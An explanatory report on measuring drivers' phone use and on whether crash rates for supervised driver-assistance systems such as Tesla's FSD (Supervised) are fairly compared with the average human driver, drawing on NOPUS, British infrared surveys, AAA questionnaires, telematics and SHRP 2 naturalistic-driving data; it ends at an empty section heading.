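# Phone use among drivers as a benchmark for judging driver-assistance systems against the human average

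## Driver assistance, distraction and the average driver

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in December 2025 that owners could text at the wheel while the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system was on, "depending on context of surrounding traffic" (Rogelberg, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, 2025). FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human watches the road the whole time. Makers of such systems defend their safety by comparing their crash rates with the rate for human drivers in general. Some of those drivers are using phones, so the benchmark already reflects phone use. People also use phones while the system is running. How fair the comparison with the average driver is depends on who is driving when the system is on, how a phone interferes with driving, and what goes into the average.

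### Who is driving

SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual classification, with six levels numbered 0 to 5. At Level 0 the car offers at most warnings and momentary help, such as automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 feature does both at once, but the human must still supervise constantly. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under limited conditions, such as a traffic jam, and the human takes over on request. Level 4 also works only under set conditions but never needs a human to take over, and Level 5 works everywhere.

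For safety claims, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-chart handout from a public education campaign, a person using a Level 2 feature is driving, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. From Level 3 upwards, that person is not driving, even in the driver's seat. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. SAE calls Level 2 "partial driving automation", but Tesla and most journalists call it driver assistance. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) contrasts Tesla, which sells a Level 2 system to people who remain responsible for the car, with Waymo, which runs Level 4 cars without human drivers in mapped areas.

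The levels describe roles, so a system's skill does not change its level. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control holds the speed still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for European approval, likewise classes FSD (Supervised) as Level 2 because of how the system divides responsibility, regardless of what the software can do.

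*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes trips on which the driver picks a destination and the car usually completes the journey without intervention, leaving the driver only to supervise. An Uber driver in San Francisco told a local newspaper that he relied on the system about 95% of the time. California law still holds him responsible throughout and forbids him to text.

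A crash rate recorded with driver assistance on depends on both the system and the driver supervising it. Suppose, for illustration, that a system left to itself would crash once every 10,000 miles, and that supervising drivers catch 99 out of 100 of its errors. There will be one crash per million miles. If the same drivers start reading their phones and catch only 90 out of 100, there will be one crash per 100,000 miles, ten times as many, even though the software is the same. Nobody can tell from the crash rate alone whether a good system had careless supervisors or a poor system had careful ones.

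Tesla credits its collision figures to the software, the driver's ability to take over, driver monitoring and driver education, and it objects to any assessment of the software's manoeuvres alone. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), told Rogelberg that if drivers are encouraged to do other things, such as texting, the existing safety assessments stop applying because the human part of the arrangement has changed. She is right about any collision rate that a maker measured while requiring drivers to watch the road. Such a rate measures supervised driving and gives little indication of what would happen if supervision lapsed.

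Drivers also differ in how well they can supervise the system. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla has promoted FSD (Supervised) as a way for older people to keep their independence. Brian White, a trial lawyer, told her that the slower reactions or failing sight that make someone want the system also make them "a poor backup for the software". White handles crash cases, so he is not a neutral source, but his point follows directly from the fact that Level 2 systems require a driver to supervise them and be ready to take over.

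Carmakers use driver monitoring, with cameras or steering sensors, to check whether the driver is attentive and issue warnings. Earlier versions of Tesla's system required periodic pressure on the steering wheel, and the company now relies mainly on a cabin camera. A driver who ignores the escalating warnings gets an order to take over immediately, and then the car slows to a stop. IIHS rates these safeguards because it sees no evidence that driver assistance makes driving safer and regards it as a convenience. Its engineers cover the camera, look down or, in hands-free systems, hold a foam block about the size of a phone, and then time the response. The standard in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) is two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a visual warning, within 10 seconds, and an emergency slowdown within 35 seconds if the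 driver does nothing. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels more than 300 metres in 10 seconds. Of the first 14 systems IIHS tested, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The two Tesla systems among them ran software from before a December 2023 recall, so their poor ratings do not apply to current cars.

### What a phone takes from a driver

A cabin camera can track a driver's eyes but cannot directly observe the driver's thoughts. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, defines distracted driving as any activity that diverts attention from driving. Road-safety agencies distinguish visual distraction, which takes the eyes off the road, from manual distraction, which takes the hands off the wheel, and cognitive distraction, which takes the mind off the task. CDC's *Distracted Driving at Work*, from the US public health agency, gives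 examples: craning to look at a crash is visual, reaching for something in the car is manual, and arguing with a passenger is cognitive.

Phones matter so much in this field because one device can produce every type of distraction. Texting produces them all at once, since the driver reads the screen, holds or taps the phone, and composes a reply. A call with the phone held to the ear occupies a hand and some thought but leaves the eyes free, while a hands-free call is mostly a cognitive distraction. CDC nonetheless states that hands-free phones are just as distracting as handheld ones, citing a 2012 paper by the National Safety Council, an American safety organisation. That claim is about attention, and only crash data can show whether the two kinds of call lead to equally many crashes.

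Driver assistance changes which of these distractions does the most harm. When the system is steering, taking a hand off the wheel is less dangerous than in an ordinary car, at least until something goes wrong. But the driver still has to watch the road and understand what the car is doing, and texting interferes with this because it occupies both the eyes and the mind.

### What the average driver is

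The "average driver's" crash rate is the number of crashes in a period divided by all the miles people drove. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists 6.18 million police-reported crashes and 3,294 billion miles driven in the United States, or about one crash every 533,000 miles.

The answer depends a good deal on what is counted. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the number of drivers in crashes is higher than the number of crashes. Many minor crashes never reach the police, and the National Safety Council (NSC) publishes an estimate that includes them. Dividing the same mileage by each count gives the following.

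| What counts as one event | Events in 2024 | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 6.18 million | 533,000 |
| Driver involved in a police-reported crash | 10.9 million | 301,000 |
| Crash of any kind, reported or not (NSC estimate) | 13.1 million | 251,000 |
| Driver involved in a crash of any kind (NSC estimate) | 23.3 million | 141,000 |
| Death | 39,254 | 84 million |

A company that counts every crash involving one of its cars is counting drivers in crashes, so the matching human figure is one of the two driver rows. Using the top row instead would make human drivers look safer than they are. Comparing only the system's serious crashes with a human figure that includes many minor ones would have the opposite effect, making the system look better than it is relative to human drivers.

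The human average mixes very different kinds of driving. NHTSA reports that in 2024, 30% of US road deaths occurred in crashes with a driver or rider over the alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre, and 29% in crashes related to speeding. Crashes with a distracted driver accounted for 8.2% of deaths, and crashes with a drowsy driver for 1.6%. These categories overlap, and a factor that was present did not necessarily cause the crash. Drivers aged 15 to 20 were involved in about 13% of fatal crashes. However, 57% of car and light-truck drivers in fatal crashes were neither drunk nor speeding and were wearing a seat belt, though other people's bad driving will have killed or injured some of them.

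The same total also combines different kinds of vehicles and roads. More than six in ten of the car and light-truck occupants who died in 2024 were in vehicles at least ten years old. Rural roads accounted for 41% of deaths and urban roads for 59%. According to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, motorcycles covered less than 1% of the miles, but their riders made up about 16% of the dead. The death rate per mile for all traffic therefore partly reflects motorcycle deaths, which have little relevance to someone choosing between two ways of driving a new car.

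The human average also changes over time. US road deaths fell by 4.3% in 2024, and CCJ's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* reports an early government estimate that they fell by about another 6.7% in 2025. A system that narrowly beat the human death rate in 2023 might not beat the 2025 rate.

Most drivers may be safer than the average, because a minority accounts for much of the risk. *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics* (Engström, Miller and colleagues, 2019) used data from a large naturalistic driving study, which filmed volunteers' ordinary driving for months, to calculate each driver's rate of crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles over three months. About 25% of the drivers accounted for 80% of the sum of these rates, so the other 75% averaged only about a quarter of the mean rate across all drivers.

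Part of this pattern is luck. Crashes are rare, so even if every driver ran the same risk, most would get through any three months without one and would appear safer than average. Engström and colleagues followed the same people for another three months, and only 40% of the high-risk drivers were still in the high-risk group. Drivers who had been in that group the first time were still 2.2 times as likely as the rest to be in it the second time, so some differences between drivers do last, but they are smaller than the first figure suggests. Near-crashes also made up most of the events, and the researchers could not predict from a driver's characteristics who would crash. It is reasonable to believe that a typical driver is safer than the average rate implies, but we cannot tell from these data by how much.

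### Three ways phone use enters a safety claim

The average human crash rate includes crashes caused by phone use, since it counts all drivers, including those who text. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of all crashes would disappear if drivers left their phones alone. A system with 10% fewer crashes than the average driver would then only match the same drivers with their phones put away. The actual share depends on how much of their driving time people spend on the phone and how much the phone raises their crash rate, and neither number appears in the crash total. With driver assistance, the human supervising the system may also be on the phone, so the system's own crash rate may include crashes caused by phone use too.

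Researchers can also compare how often drivers pick up their phones with the system on and with it off. This helps show how well people supervise the system, and researchers can measure it without waiting for crashes. The comparison is easy to get wrong, however, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, any of which could affect that choice. On a long, empty highway, for example, a driver may be more likely both to turn on the system and to look at the phone, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A convincing comparison must use the same drivers on similar roads.

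The remaining use of the benchmark is to describe what drivers would do without the system. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that texting at the wheel is "really what people want to do". If people are going to text regardless, the argument goes, texting with the system on should be compared with texting without it, rather than with attentive driving. But a survey of how many drivers use phones cannot establish what people would have done on the same trips without the system. A driver might text for one minute of a half-hour drive in an ordinary car and for ten minutes of the same drive with the system on. At most one of those ten minutes replaces texting that would have happened anyway. For the other nine, the driver would otherwise have had the phone down.

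## How phone use by drivers is measured

A claim that "a third of drivers use their phones" could describe prevalence among drivers on the road at one moment, among the trips they make, or among people who hold licences. Researchers use roadside observation for the first, phone sensors that record trips and driving time for the second, and questionnaires about people's own habits for the third. Published figures range from 0.3% to 61%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count and how. Anyone comparing a driver-assistance system with phone-using humans therefore needs to know what their figure measures.

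### Observers at stop signs and traffic lights

The main American source is the National Occupant Protection Use Survey, or NOPUS, whose latest results appear in NHTSA's *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2024* (2026). It is the only survey that observes drivers' use of devices at a random sample of sites across the United States. In June 2024, trained observers stood at 1,420 intersections and recorded what the drivers of 64,151 passenger vehicles were doing, without interviewing anyone. They worked between about 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. They looked only at vehicles stopped at a sign or a light because they also had to estimate the age and race of the people inside.

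The observers look for three behaviours. They count a driver as holding a phone to the ear if the object looks like a phone, whether the driver is talking or listening to a message. They count a driver as speaking with a visible headset if they see a headset with a microphone and the driver seems to speak during a look of about 10 seconds, although the driver may be talking to a passenger. The third behaviour, visibly manipulating a handheld device, includes texting, dialling, checking a map, playing a game, and holding the phone in front of the face to talk on speaker, but not pressing buttons on the dashboard. Observers cannot see what is on the screen, so the share of drivers in this category is not a texting rate.

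In 2024, 1.9% of drivers held a phone to the ear, 0.5% spoke with a visible headset and 4.5% handled a device (95% confidence interval 3.7% to 5.4%). NHTSA interprets these as percentages of drivers at an average daylight moment, which means about 538,000 drivers were handling a device at once. Adding the phone-to-ear and handling figures gives at most 6.4% of drivers in handheld phone use. In 2015, holding a phone to the ear was more common than handling a device, at 3.8% compared with 2.2%.

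The rate of handling varies a great deal between groups of drivers and kinds of traffic.

| Drivers observed | Handling a device, 2023 | Handling a device, 2024 | 95% interval, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.7–5.4% |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 7.7% | 8.7% | 6.6–11.5% |
| Aged 25 to 69 | 2.8% | 4.4% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Aged 70 and over | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.8–1.8% |
| In states that ban handheld use | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.1–5.4% |
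| In states without such a ban | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.1–6.6% |
| In urban areas | 3.6% | 5.6% | 4.6–6.8% |
| In rural areas | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.7–2.7% |
| In heavy traffic | 3.6% | 5.8% | 4.7–7.1% |
| In light traffic | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.2–2.5% |
| Alone in the vehicle | 3.7% | 5.4% | 4.4–6.5% |
| With at least one passenger | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.5–2.6% |

Observers guess the drivers' ages. The rate for the youngest group is the highest since NHTSA began collecting these data in 2005, but its increase since 2023 is well within sampling error. Drivers aged 25 to 69, who are far more numerous, account for most of the national rise.

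Drivers in states with a handheld ban handled devices less often than drivers in other states (4.1% against 5.2%). This is weak evidence that bans work, because the intervals overlap and states that pass bans may differ from the others in ways that also affect phone use. Phone use varies much more with traffic and the presence of passengers. A driver alone in heavy city traffic is much more likely to have a phone in hand than one on a quiet rural road with a passenger, a difference that a single national percentage does not show.

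The overall increase, from 3.0% to 4.5% in a year, is statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the change runs from 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points. NHTSA also introduced a redesigned sample in 2024, with more sites on main roads and highways and fewer on local roads, and observers recorded 24% more vehicles at 13% fewer sites. Statistical weighting should correct for the new mix of roads. The rate also rose within urban areas and on ordinary surface streets, so a shift towards busier kinds of road cannot easily explain the whole increase. But the individual sites also changed, so some of the rise may come from the redesign.

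In 2021, observers mistakenly counted drivers who were using the car's built-in infotainment screen as handling a handheld device. This inflated that year's estimate of 3.4%, and NHTSA does not know by how much, according to its report *Driver Electronic Device Use in 2021* (2022). The agency's charts do not connect the 2021 point to the years on either side.

NOPUS observers also cannot see calls made through the car's own Bluetooth system, a phone on speaker in a dashboard holder, or an earpiece under the driver's hair. NHTSA estimates these hands-free calls using a 2016 questionnaire, in which 67% of the drivers who used phones said they tended to go hands-free and 33% handheld. Multiplying the 1.9% of drivers with a phone to the ear by 67/33 gives 3.9% on hands-free calls, and adding the two gives 5.8% of drivers "using some type of phone". That total leaves out the 4.5% who were handling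 a device, so it is an estimate of how many drivers are on a call, and it depends on what people said about their habits a decade ago.

The survey's most serious limitation for judging driver assistance is that it observes only stopped vehicles. A driver who reads messages only at red lights counts the same as one who reads them at 60 miles an hour, and people may well pick up the phone because they have stopped. Observers on expressway exit ramps see drivers who have just left a highway, but the survey includes no observations at highway speed or after dark.

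### Moving traffic and infrared cameras

Some observers watch moving traffic. Preusser Research Group, a research contractor, developed a method for this in an NHTSA project on police enforcement, and Maine has used it every April since 2018 except 2020. The observer picks a point far enough down the road that vehicles are visible but their drivers are not, then records the next vehicle to pass that point in the nearest lane. This prevents the observer from choosing drivers because they have phones.

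In April 2025, observers in Maine recorded 9,964 drivers at 80 sites. They found that 4.7% were using a handheld phone, up from 3.7% the year before, with 3.0% handling the phone and 1.8% holding it to the ear. The handling rate is lower than the national rate for stopped vehicles, which may be because drivers wait for red lights to do some of their texting. But Maine is largely rural and has a handheld ban, and either could also explain the difference.

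Maine's results give a better test of a ban than the comparison between states. The ban took effect in September 2019. Handheld use averaged 6.2% in the two surveys before it and 3.9% in the five from 2021 to 2025. Holding a phone to the ear fell from 3.7% to 1.8%, while handling fell only from 3.1% to 2.6%. The pandemic began between the two periods and there was no comparison state, so some of the decline may have other causes. Rates from small samples are also unstable. In Kennebec County, the rate was 6.3% among 733 drivers in 2025 but averaged 2.6% over the five years since the ban.

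Observers in England have found much less phone use. The Department for Transport's *Mobile phone use by drivers* (2024) puts it at 0.3% of drivers on weekdays in autumn 2023 (0.2% of car drivers and 0.6% of van drivers). Holding a phone while driving is illegal in Britain, so this is also an offence rate. An infrared camera on a survey vehicle took two pictures of each passing vehicle at 25 sites, and analysts examined them later. In 2021, when the department used ordinary video, the figure for Great Britain was 1.0%. Phone use may have fallen after Parliament tightened the law in March 2022, but the department does not claim this, because the change of method could also explain the drop.

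A test on the A5, a main road, suggests that the method of measurement explains most of the difference. In *2023 Mobile phone and seatbelt survey*, Stephenson (2024) compares results from roadside observers and an infrared camera for the same 3,356 vehicles. The observers recorded 32 drivers on the phone (0.95%), while analysts of the camera's pictures found 10 (0.30%). Observers had trouble telling what drivers were holding, and an electronic cigarette is easy to mistake for a phone. They had many chances to make such mistakes, since 2.75% of drivers in the main survey were doing something with their hands, such as eating, smoking or grooming. The camera can undercount because it misses phones below the steering wheel, but Stephenson expects few such cases.

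When a behaviour is this rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false cases than true ones. If the camera's count was right, the observers tripled the rate by misjudging about 22 of more than 3,300 drivers, or 0.7%. Correcting for the same error rate in NOPUS would matter less, lowering the handling figure from 4.5% to about 3.8%. NOPUS observers should also make fewer mistakes, because they spend 10 seconds beside a stopped car instead of glimpsing a passing one.

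In another test on the same road, analysts looked for phone users at two cameras about 200 metres apart. Of 14 drivers on the phone at the first camera, only 3 were still using it at the second, while other drivers had started in between. A car covers 200 metres in seven or eight seconds at 60 miles an hour, so a lot of this phone use must come in short bursts. Drivers may also have put the phone down because they saw the second camera, which was in plain view on a vehicle resembling those police use for enforcement. Stephenson considers the test inconclusive on whether they did. All 38 drivers without a seat belt at the first camera were still without one at the second.

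Infrared cameras also work in the dark. At three English sites, 0.8% of drivers were on the phone between 6 p.m. and midnight, compared with 0.3% by day. The evening visits took place in February and the daytime ones in October, and the Department for Transport did not weight the comparison for traffic. Still, the difference suggests that daylight surveys may not represent the whole day.

Police in Britain now use cameras of this kind for enforcement, on both poles and vehicles. Offence rates from these cameras tend to understate phone use, because drivers who know where a camera is can briefly put the phone down, and police need a picture clear enough to support a penalty. Court statistics are an even less direct measure. According to the Department for Transport, prosecutions for handheld phone use fell from 35,300 in 2010 to 4,900 in 2020, then rose to 15,300 in 2023. Drivers' habits can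 hardly have changed that much, so policing probably explains much of the swing.

In Ireland, the Road Safety Authority's *RSA Survey Finds Drop in Drivers Using Mobile Devices* (2025) reports handheld use by 6% of drivers in 2024, down from 9% in 2023, based on almost 26,000 roadside observations. The 2024 rate is twenty times the English figure. A real difference that large between neighbouring countries is hard to believe, though Irish drivers may well use their phones more than English ones. A rate from one country's survey is therefore a poor benchmark for drivers in another, unless the observers used the same method.

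### What drivers say about themselves

Questionnaires can cover phone use that observers cannot see, such as hands-free calls and phone use at night, as long as drivers remember it and are willing to admit it. The longest-running American series comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by the AAA motoring clubs. The latest edition, *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026), surveyed 2,699 licensed drivers in July and August 2025. The respondents had all driven in the previous 30 days and belonged to a standing panel that a polling firm had recruited at random.

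Of the American drivers surveyed, 38% said they had read a text or email on a phone while driving in those 30 days, 28% had typed or sent one, 32% had held a phone and talked, and 10% had scrolled through social media. Only hands-free use was reported by a majority, at 61%, and that question covered talking, texting and emailing together. These figures therefore do not show that most American drivers admit to texting with a phone in the hand.

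Most drivers who admitted typing messages at the wheel said they did so only occasionally. Of all drivers, 1.0% said they typed messages regularly, 2.2% fairly often, 16.5% a few times and 8.0% just once. A driver who sent one text in a month counts the same towards the 28% total as one who texts on every commute.

The true figures are probably higher, because people tend to under-report behaviour that they consider dangerous or that others disapprove of. In the same survey, 93% of drivers rated texting at the wheel as very or extremely dangerous, and 94% thought that people important to them would disapprove of it. Zhang and Steinbach list under-reporting among the survey's possible biases. Respondents were readier to report phone use by others, with 88% saying that drivers in their neighbourhood used phones at the wheel at least sometimes. About 60% thought they handled distractions better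 than other drivers did, and 6% thought they were worse.

In the previous year's survey, 28% of respondents said they had texted, 37% had read messages and 36% had talked on a handheld phone (AAA, 2025). Texting and reading hardly changed between the two surveys, but talking on a handheld phone became somewhat less common, in line with the long decline NOPUS observers have recorded in drivers holding phones to their ears.

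The wording of a survey question and the period it covers can affect the results as much as drivers' behaviour does. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales for 2019 to 2020, which the Department for Transport cites, 46.9% of drivers said they had used a phone while driving or waiting in traffic in the past 12 months. Most of them had used Bluetooth, voice commands or a dashboard holder, and 6.4% of drivers said they had held the phone. The American survey covered one month instead of 12 but found several times as much handheld use. Drivers in England and Wales may hold their phones less, but they may also have under-reported it, because holding the phone was an offence and they were answering a government survey about crime.

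### What the phone's own sensors record

Telematics uses data from the driver's phone instead of an observer's guess or the driver's memory. The driver installs an app, usually from an insurer that offers a discount for safe driving, and the phone records each trip. GPS gives the speed and location, the gyroscope detects when the phone rotates, and the app can tell whether the screen is unlocked.

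Analysts then need a rule that turns these signals into "handheld use". IIHS's *Drivers use their cellphones more when speeding, telematics data show* (2026) describes one such rule, which counts the driver as handling the phone when the gyroscope detects a significant rotation while the screen is unlocked. The screen condition excludes a locked phone sliding across the passenger seat, and the rotation condition excludes an unlocked phone showing a map in a holder. The researchers add up the seconds that meet both conditions and divide by total driving time. However, the sensors cannot show directly whether the driver or a passenger turned the phone.

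Cambridge Mobile Telematics, which supplies such apps to insurers, provided the data for that study and publishes its own statistics in *The State of US Road Risk*. The company measures different kinds of phone use separately. "Phone motion" means that someone moved the phone while the car was moving, even without touching the screen. "Screen interaction" means tapping the screen, including on a phone in a holder. A handheld call is an active call with the sound coming from the phone itself. The company reports its 2024 results in seconds per hour of driving, and dividing by 3,600 gives the share of driving time.

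| Measure, 2024 | Seconds per hour | Share of driving time | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen interaction | 116 | 3.2% | 52.7% |
| Phone motion | 82 | 2.3% | 30.3% |
| Handheld call | 28 | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Hands-free call | 229 | 6.4% | 14.7% |

The rows cannot be added together because they overlap. A driver who picks up the phone and types, for example, produces both motion and screen interaction. Drivers handle their phones briefly on many trips and make long handheld calls on few. If trips with and without phone use were equally long, a trip with any phone motion would include about four and a half minutes of it per hour, and a trip with a handheld call would include about 14 minutes of calling per hour.

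The true rate of phone use among all drivers is probably higher than the table suggests. Everyone in this sample knowingly enrolled in an insurance programme that monitors driving, and many insurers use phone motion and screen interaction to set the premium. People who expect to do badly therefore have a reason not to enrol, and the premium gives enrolled drivers a reason to use their phones less. Cambridge Mobile Telematics bases its year-to-year comparisons on each driver's first 14 days, to capture their habits early on, but drivers know from the first day that the app is running.

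The company's trend is also the opposite of NOPUS's. Phone motion fell by 11% between 2023 and 2024, and screen interaction by 9%, while the share of drivers whom roadside observers saw handling a device rose by half. Both could be correct, because the two methods cover different parts of a trip. According to Streetsblog USA's *The Inconvenient Truth Behind the Pandemic Rise in Distracted Driving* (2024), an earlier analysis by the company counted phone handling only when the car was moving at 10 miles an hour or more. NOPUS observers count only drivers who have stopped. If people started saving their messages for red lights, the company's figure would fall and the NOPUS figure would rise. But the roadside sample changed in 2024, and the mix of insurance customers changes every year, so these data do not show whether phone use is rising or falling.

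Telematics is most useful on roads where observers cannot stand. IIHS researchers analysed nearly 600,000 trips from July to October 2024, each at least 18 minutes long and partly on an interstate highway, and excluded time spent in slow traffic or at intersections. On freeways and similar roads, the share of time that drivers spent handling the phone was 12% higher for every 5 miles an hour they were over the speed limit, compared with 3% on other roads. Safety researchers had believed that drivers used phones mostly at low speeds, which IIHS attributes partly to earlier studies that combined normal driving with time stopped or in jams. People who take one risk may also take others, so the finding does not show that speeding causes phone use. However, a national average measured at intersections is a poor match for drivers who speed on highways, where many people use driver assistance.

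Telematics firms sell monitoring to insurers, and they can use a high rate of distraction to argue that it is needed and a falling rate to argue that it works. Cambridge Mobile Telematics estimates that the fall in screen interaction in 2024 prevented more than 105,000 crashes and nearly 480 deaths. That estimate depends on the company's own figures for how crash rates change with phone use. Outsiders cannot check it because the company published the chart of that relationship without a scale on the vertical axis, to protect proprietary information. The seconds-per-hour figures are more trustworthy because they need fewer assumptions, though they also come from private data.

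The company also changes its units. Motor Finance Online, citing a company press release, reports that American drivers tapped their phones 23.6 times per 100 miles in 2025. This figure cannot be compared directly with the older series, which is in seconds per hour, because converting between the two requires knowing how fast people were driving and how long each tap took.

### One driver, three percentages

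The figures can differ this much and still all be true. Suppose a driver, Dana, makes 60 trips a month of 20 minutes each, or 20 hours of driving. Dana picks up the phone on 20 of those trips, a third of the total, for an average of 2 minutes and 42 seconds on each. That adds up to 54 minutes a month, or 4.5% of the driving time.

An observer who looked into Dana's car at a random moment would have a 4.5% chance of seeing the phone in use. An insurer's app would record phone use on a third of Dana's trips. On a questionnaire, Dana would report using a phone at the wheel in the past month. If every driver were like Dana, the three methods would give figures of 4.5% of drivers at a given moment, a third of trips, and 100% of drivers in the past month, all for the same behaviour.

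The figures cannot be converted into one another without knowing how phone use is spread among drivers. Suppose instead that 45 drivers in every 1,000 use the phone the whole time they drive and the other 955 never use it. Observers would still record 4.5%, but the app would now record phone use on only 4.5% of trips, and only 4.5% of drivers would answer yes.

Real drivers fall somewhere between these extremes, and the American figures are hard to reconcile. If the 38% who admitted to reading messages did all the device handling that NOPUS observers saw, they would have to do it for about 12% of their driving time, or seven minutes in every hour. Yet most of them told Zhang and Steinbach that they had read messages only "a few times" in the month. Part of the gap arises because observers also count drivers who are checking a map or talking on speaker. Drivers may also use phones more at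 red lights than while moving, and many probably underreport their use.

Crash rates are calculated per mile, so the share of driving time spent using a phone is much more useful for judging them than the share of drivers who use one. Treating the 28% of drivers who text as 28% of miles driven would overstate texting by a factor of at least six. The NOPUS figure is not a share of miles either, because it includes drivers stopped at red lights. The 2.3% figure for phone motion suits the comparison better, but it comes from drivers who had agreed to be monitored.

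### What police record after a crash

Police reports record phone use only in crashes, and they yield the smallest American figures. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) reports that police recorded a driver using a cellphone in 404 of 36,297 fatal crashes, or 1.1%. These crashes killed 437 people. Among police-reported crashes of every severity, the estimate is 67,518 out of 6.18 million, also 1.1%. The count covers any crash in which a driver was distracted by using a phone, including making a hands-free call or reaching for the phone, whether or not the phone caused the crash.

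These police records probably miss most phone use. Of the 55,620 drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, police recorded 406, or 0.7%, as using a phone. Sensors detect the phone in motion for 2.3% of driving time, even among insurance customers who know they are being monitored, and roadside observers record still higher rates. If phone use had no effect on crash risk, it should be roughly as common among drivers in crashes as in ordinary driving. The police figures, if complete, would therefore mean that picking up a phone protects a driver from a fatal crash. Fatal crashes happen at different times and places from ordinary driving, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

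The undercount has mostly practical causes. An officer arrives after the crash and often has only the driver's account of what happened, and a driver who was texting has reason not to mention it. If the driver died, the officer depends on witnesses, and there may be none. Report forms differ between jurisdictions, some have no field for distraction, and authorities are slow to update them for new devices. NHTSA warns that these differences may also cause overreporting in some states.

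Some crashes involving phones are also coded under vaguer headings, such as "careless/inattentive" or "distraction (distracted), details unknown". This may happen when the officer's report does not mention a phone. Police recorded distraction in 2,955 fatal crashes in 2024 but named a phone in only 404 (14%) of them. The true number of fatal crashes involving phones is therefore likely to be well above 404, though the police data cannot show how far above.

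British records have the same weakness. Police Professional's *Illegal phone use while driving hits eight-year high* cites 340 collisions in 2024 in which a driver's use of a mobile device was a contributory factor, 20 of them fatal. These figures cover only collisions where an officer attended and recorded a cause, and the Department for Transport cautions that they could be underestimates. To estimate what distraction costs the United States, NHTSA relied on a naturalistic driving study instead of police reports.

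## How much phone use adds to the average driver's crash risk

Phone use causes about 6% of American crashes and all forms of distraction together cause about 29%, according to estimates that NHTSA repeated in April 2026. Both estimates come from a naturalistic driving study. Researchers agree that texting while driving is dangerous, but their estimates range from about two to six times the normal risk, largely because they compare texting drivers with different baselines.

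### Filming the seconds before a crash

*Crash Risk of Cell Phone Use While Driving* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) describes the study, which is part of the Second Strategic Highway Research Program, or SHRP 2. Between October 2010 and December 2013, researchers put cameras and sensors in the cars of 3,593 volunteers in six parts of the United States. Software searched the recordings for hard braking, swerving and other signs of trouble, and flagged about 700,000 moments. Trained coders checked these on video and found roughly 1,500 crashes, of which about 640 were only tyres clipping a kerb. None of the other 900 killed anyone, and 621 of them were minor, with little or no damage.

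For each crash, the coders went through the video of the driver's face and hands frame by frame. Most analyses use what they saw from five seconds before the event that set off the crash (such as the car in front braking) to one second after it.

The coders also watched about 20,000 clips of ordinary driving to see whether drivers were on the phone more often before crashes than at other times. The researchers picked the clips at random, with more from people who drove more, so the clips represent the volunteers' driving time.

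Researchers use an odds ratio to estimate how much phone use adds to crash risk. *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving* (Young, 2017) reconstructed the counts behind a well-known estimate for talking on a handheld phone.

| | Talking on a handheld phone | No side activity |
|---|---|---|
| Clips before a crash | 34 | 235 |
| Clips of ordinary driving | 626 | 9,420 |

The clips of ordinary driving included 6.6 of talking for every 100 with no side activity, and the clips from before crashes included 14.5 for every 100. Dividing 14.5 by 6.6 gives an odds ratio of 2.2. Because the ordinary clips are a sample of driving time, this is close to a relative risk, which means that drivers who were talking crashed about 2.2 times as often per minute as drivers who were only driving.

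### What counts as normal driving

Dingus, Guo and colleagues (2016) published that estimate in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, which covers 905 SHRP 2 crashes. Earlier studies recorded so few crashes that researchers also counted near-crashes, and this was the first analysis of causes to use crashes alone. The odds ratio for handheld phone use overall was 3.6. Dialling had the highest ratio, at 12.2, followed by texting at 6.1, reaching for the phone at 4.8, browsing at 2.7 and talking at 2.2. Coders saw some distraction before 68.3% of the crashes.

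All these ratios use "model driving" as the comparison group, meaning the driver was alert, attentive and sober. Real drivers spend much of their time doing something else as well. Young found no side activity in only 235 of the 776 crash clips in which the driver was not talking on a phone. In the rest, the driver was texting, eating, chatting with a passenger or doing something else. Leaving those clips out makes the comparison group safer, which raises the odds ratio. Comparing drivers who were talking with all those who were not gives a ratio of only 1.3, based on Young's counts of 34 talking and 776 not talking before crashes, and 626 talking and 18,991 not talking in ordinary driving.

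Drivers who were talking were also doing something else in 53% of the clips before crashes but only 15% of the clips of ordinary driving, so the estimate for talking includes some of the risk of other activities. Dropping these clips leaves 16 crashes and 534 ordinary clips, and the ratio against model driving falls from 2.2 to 1.2. Sixteen crashes are too few to distinguish a ratio of 1.2 from no effect. Model driving also included some errors, with 8% of its ordinary clips showing one such as speeding.

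The best comparison depends on the purpose. Something like model driving is the right baseline for measuring how a phone user differs from an attentive driver. To find out how much phones add to the average crash rate, researchers should compare phone use with all other driving, including driving with other distractions.

### Comparing drivers with themselves

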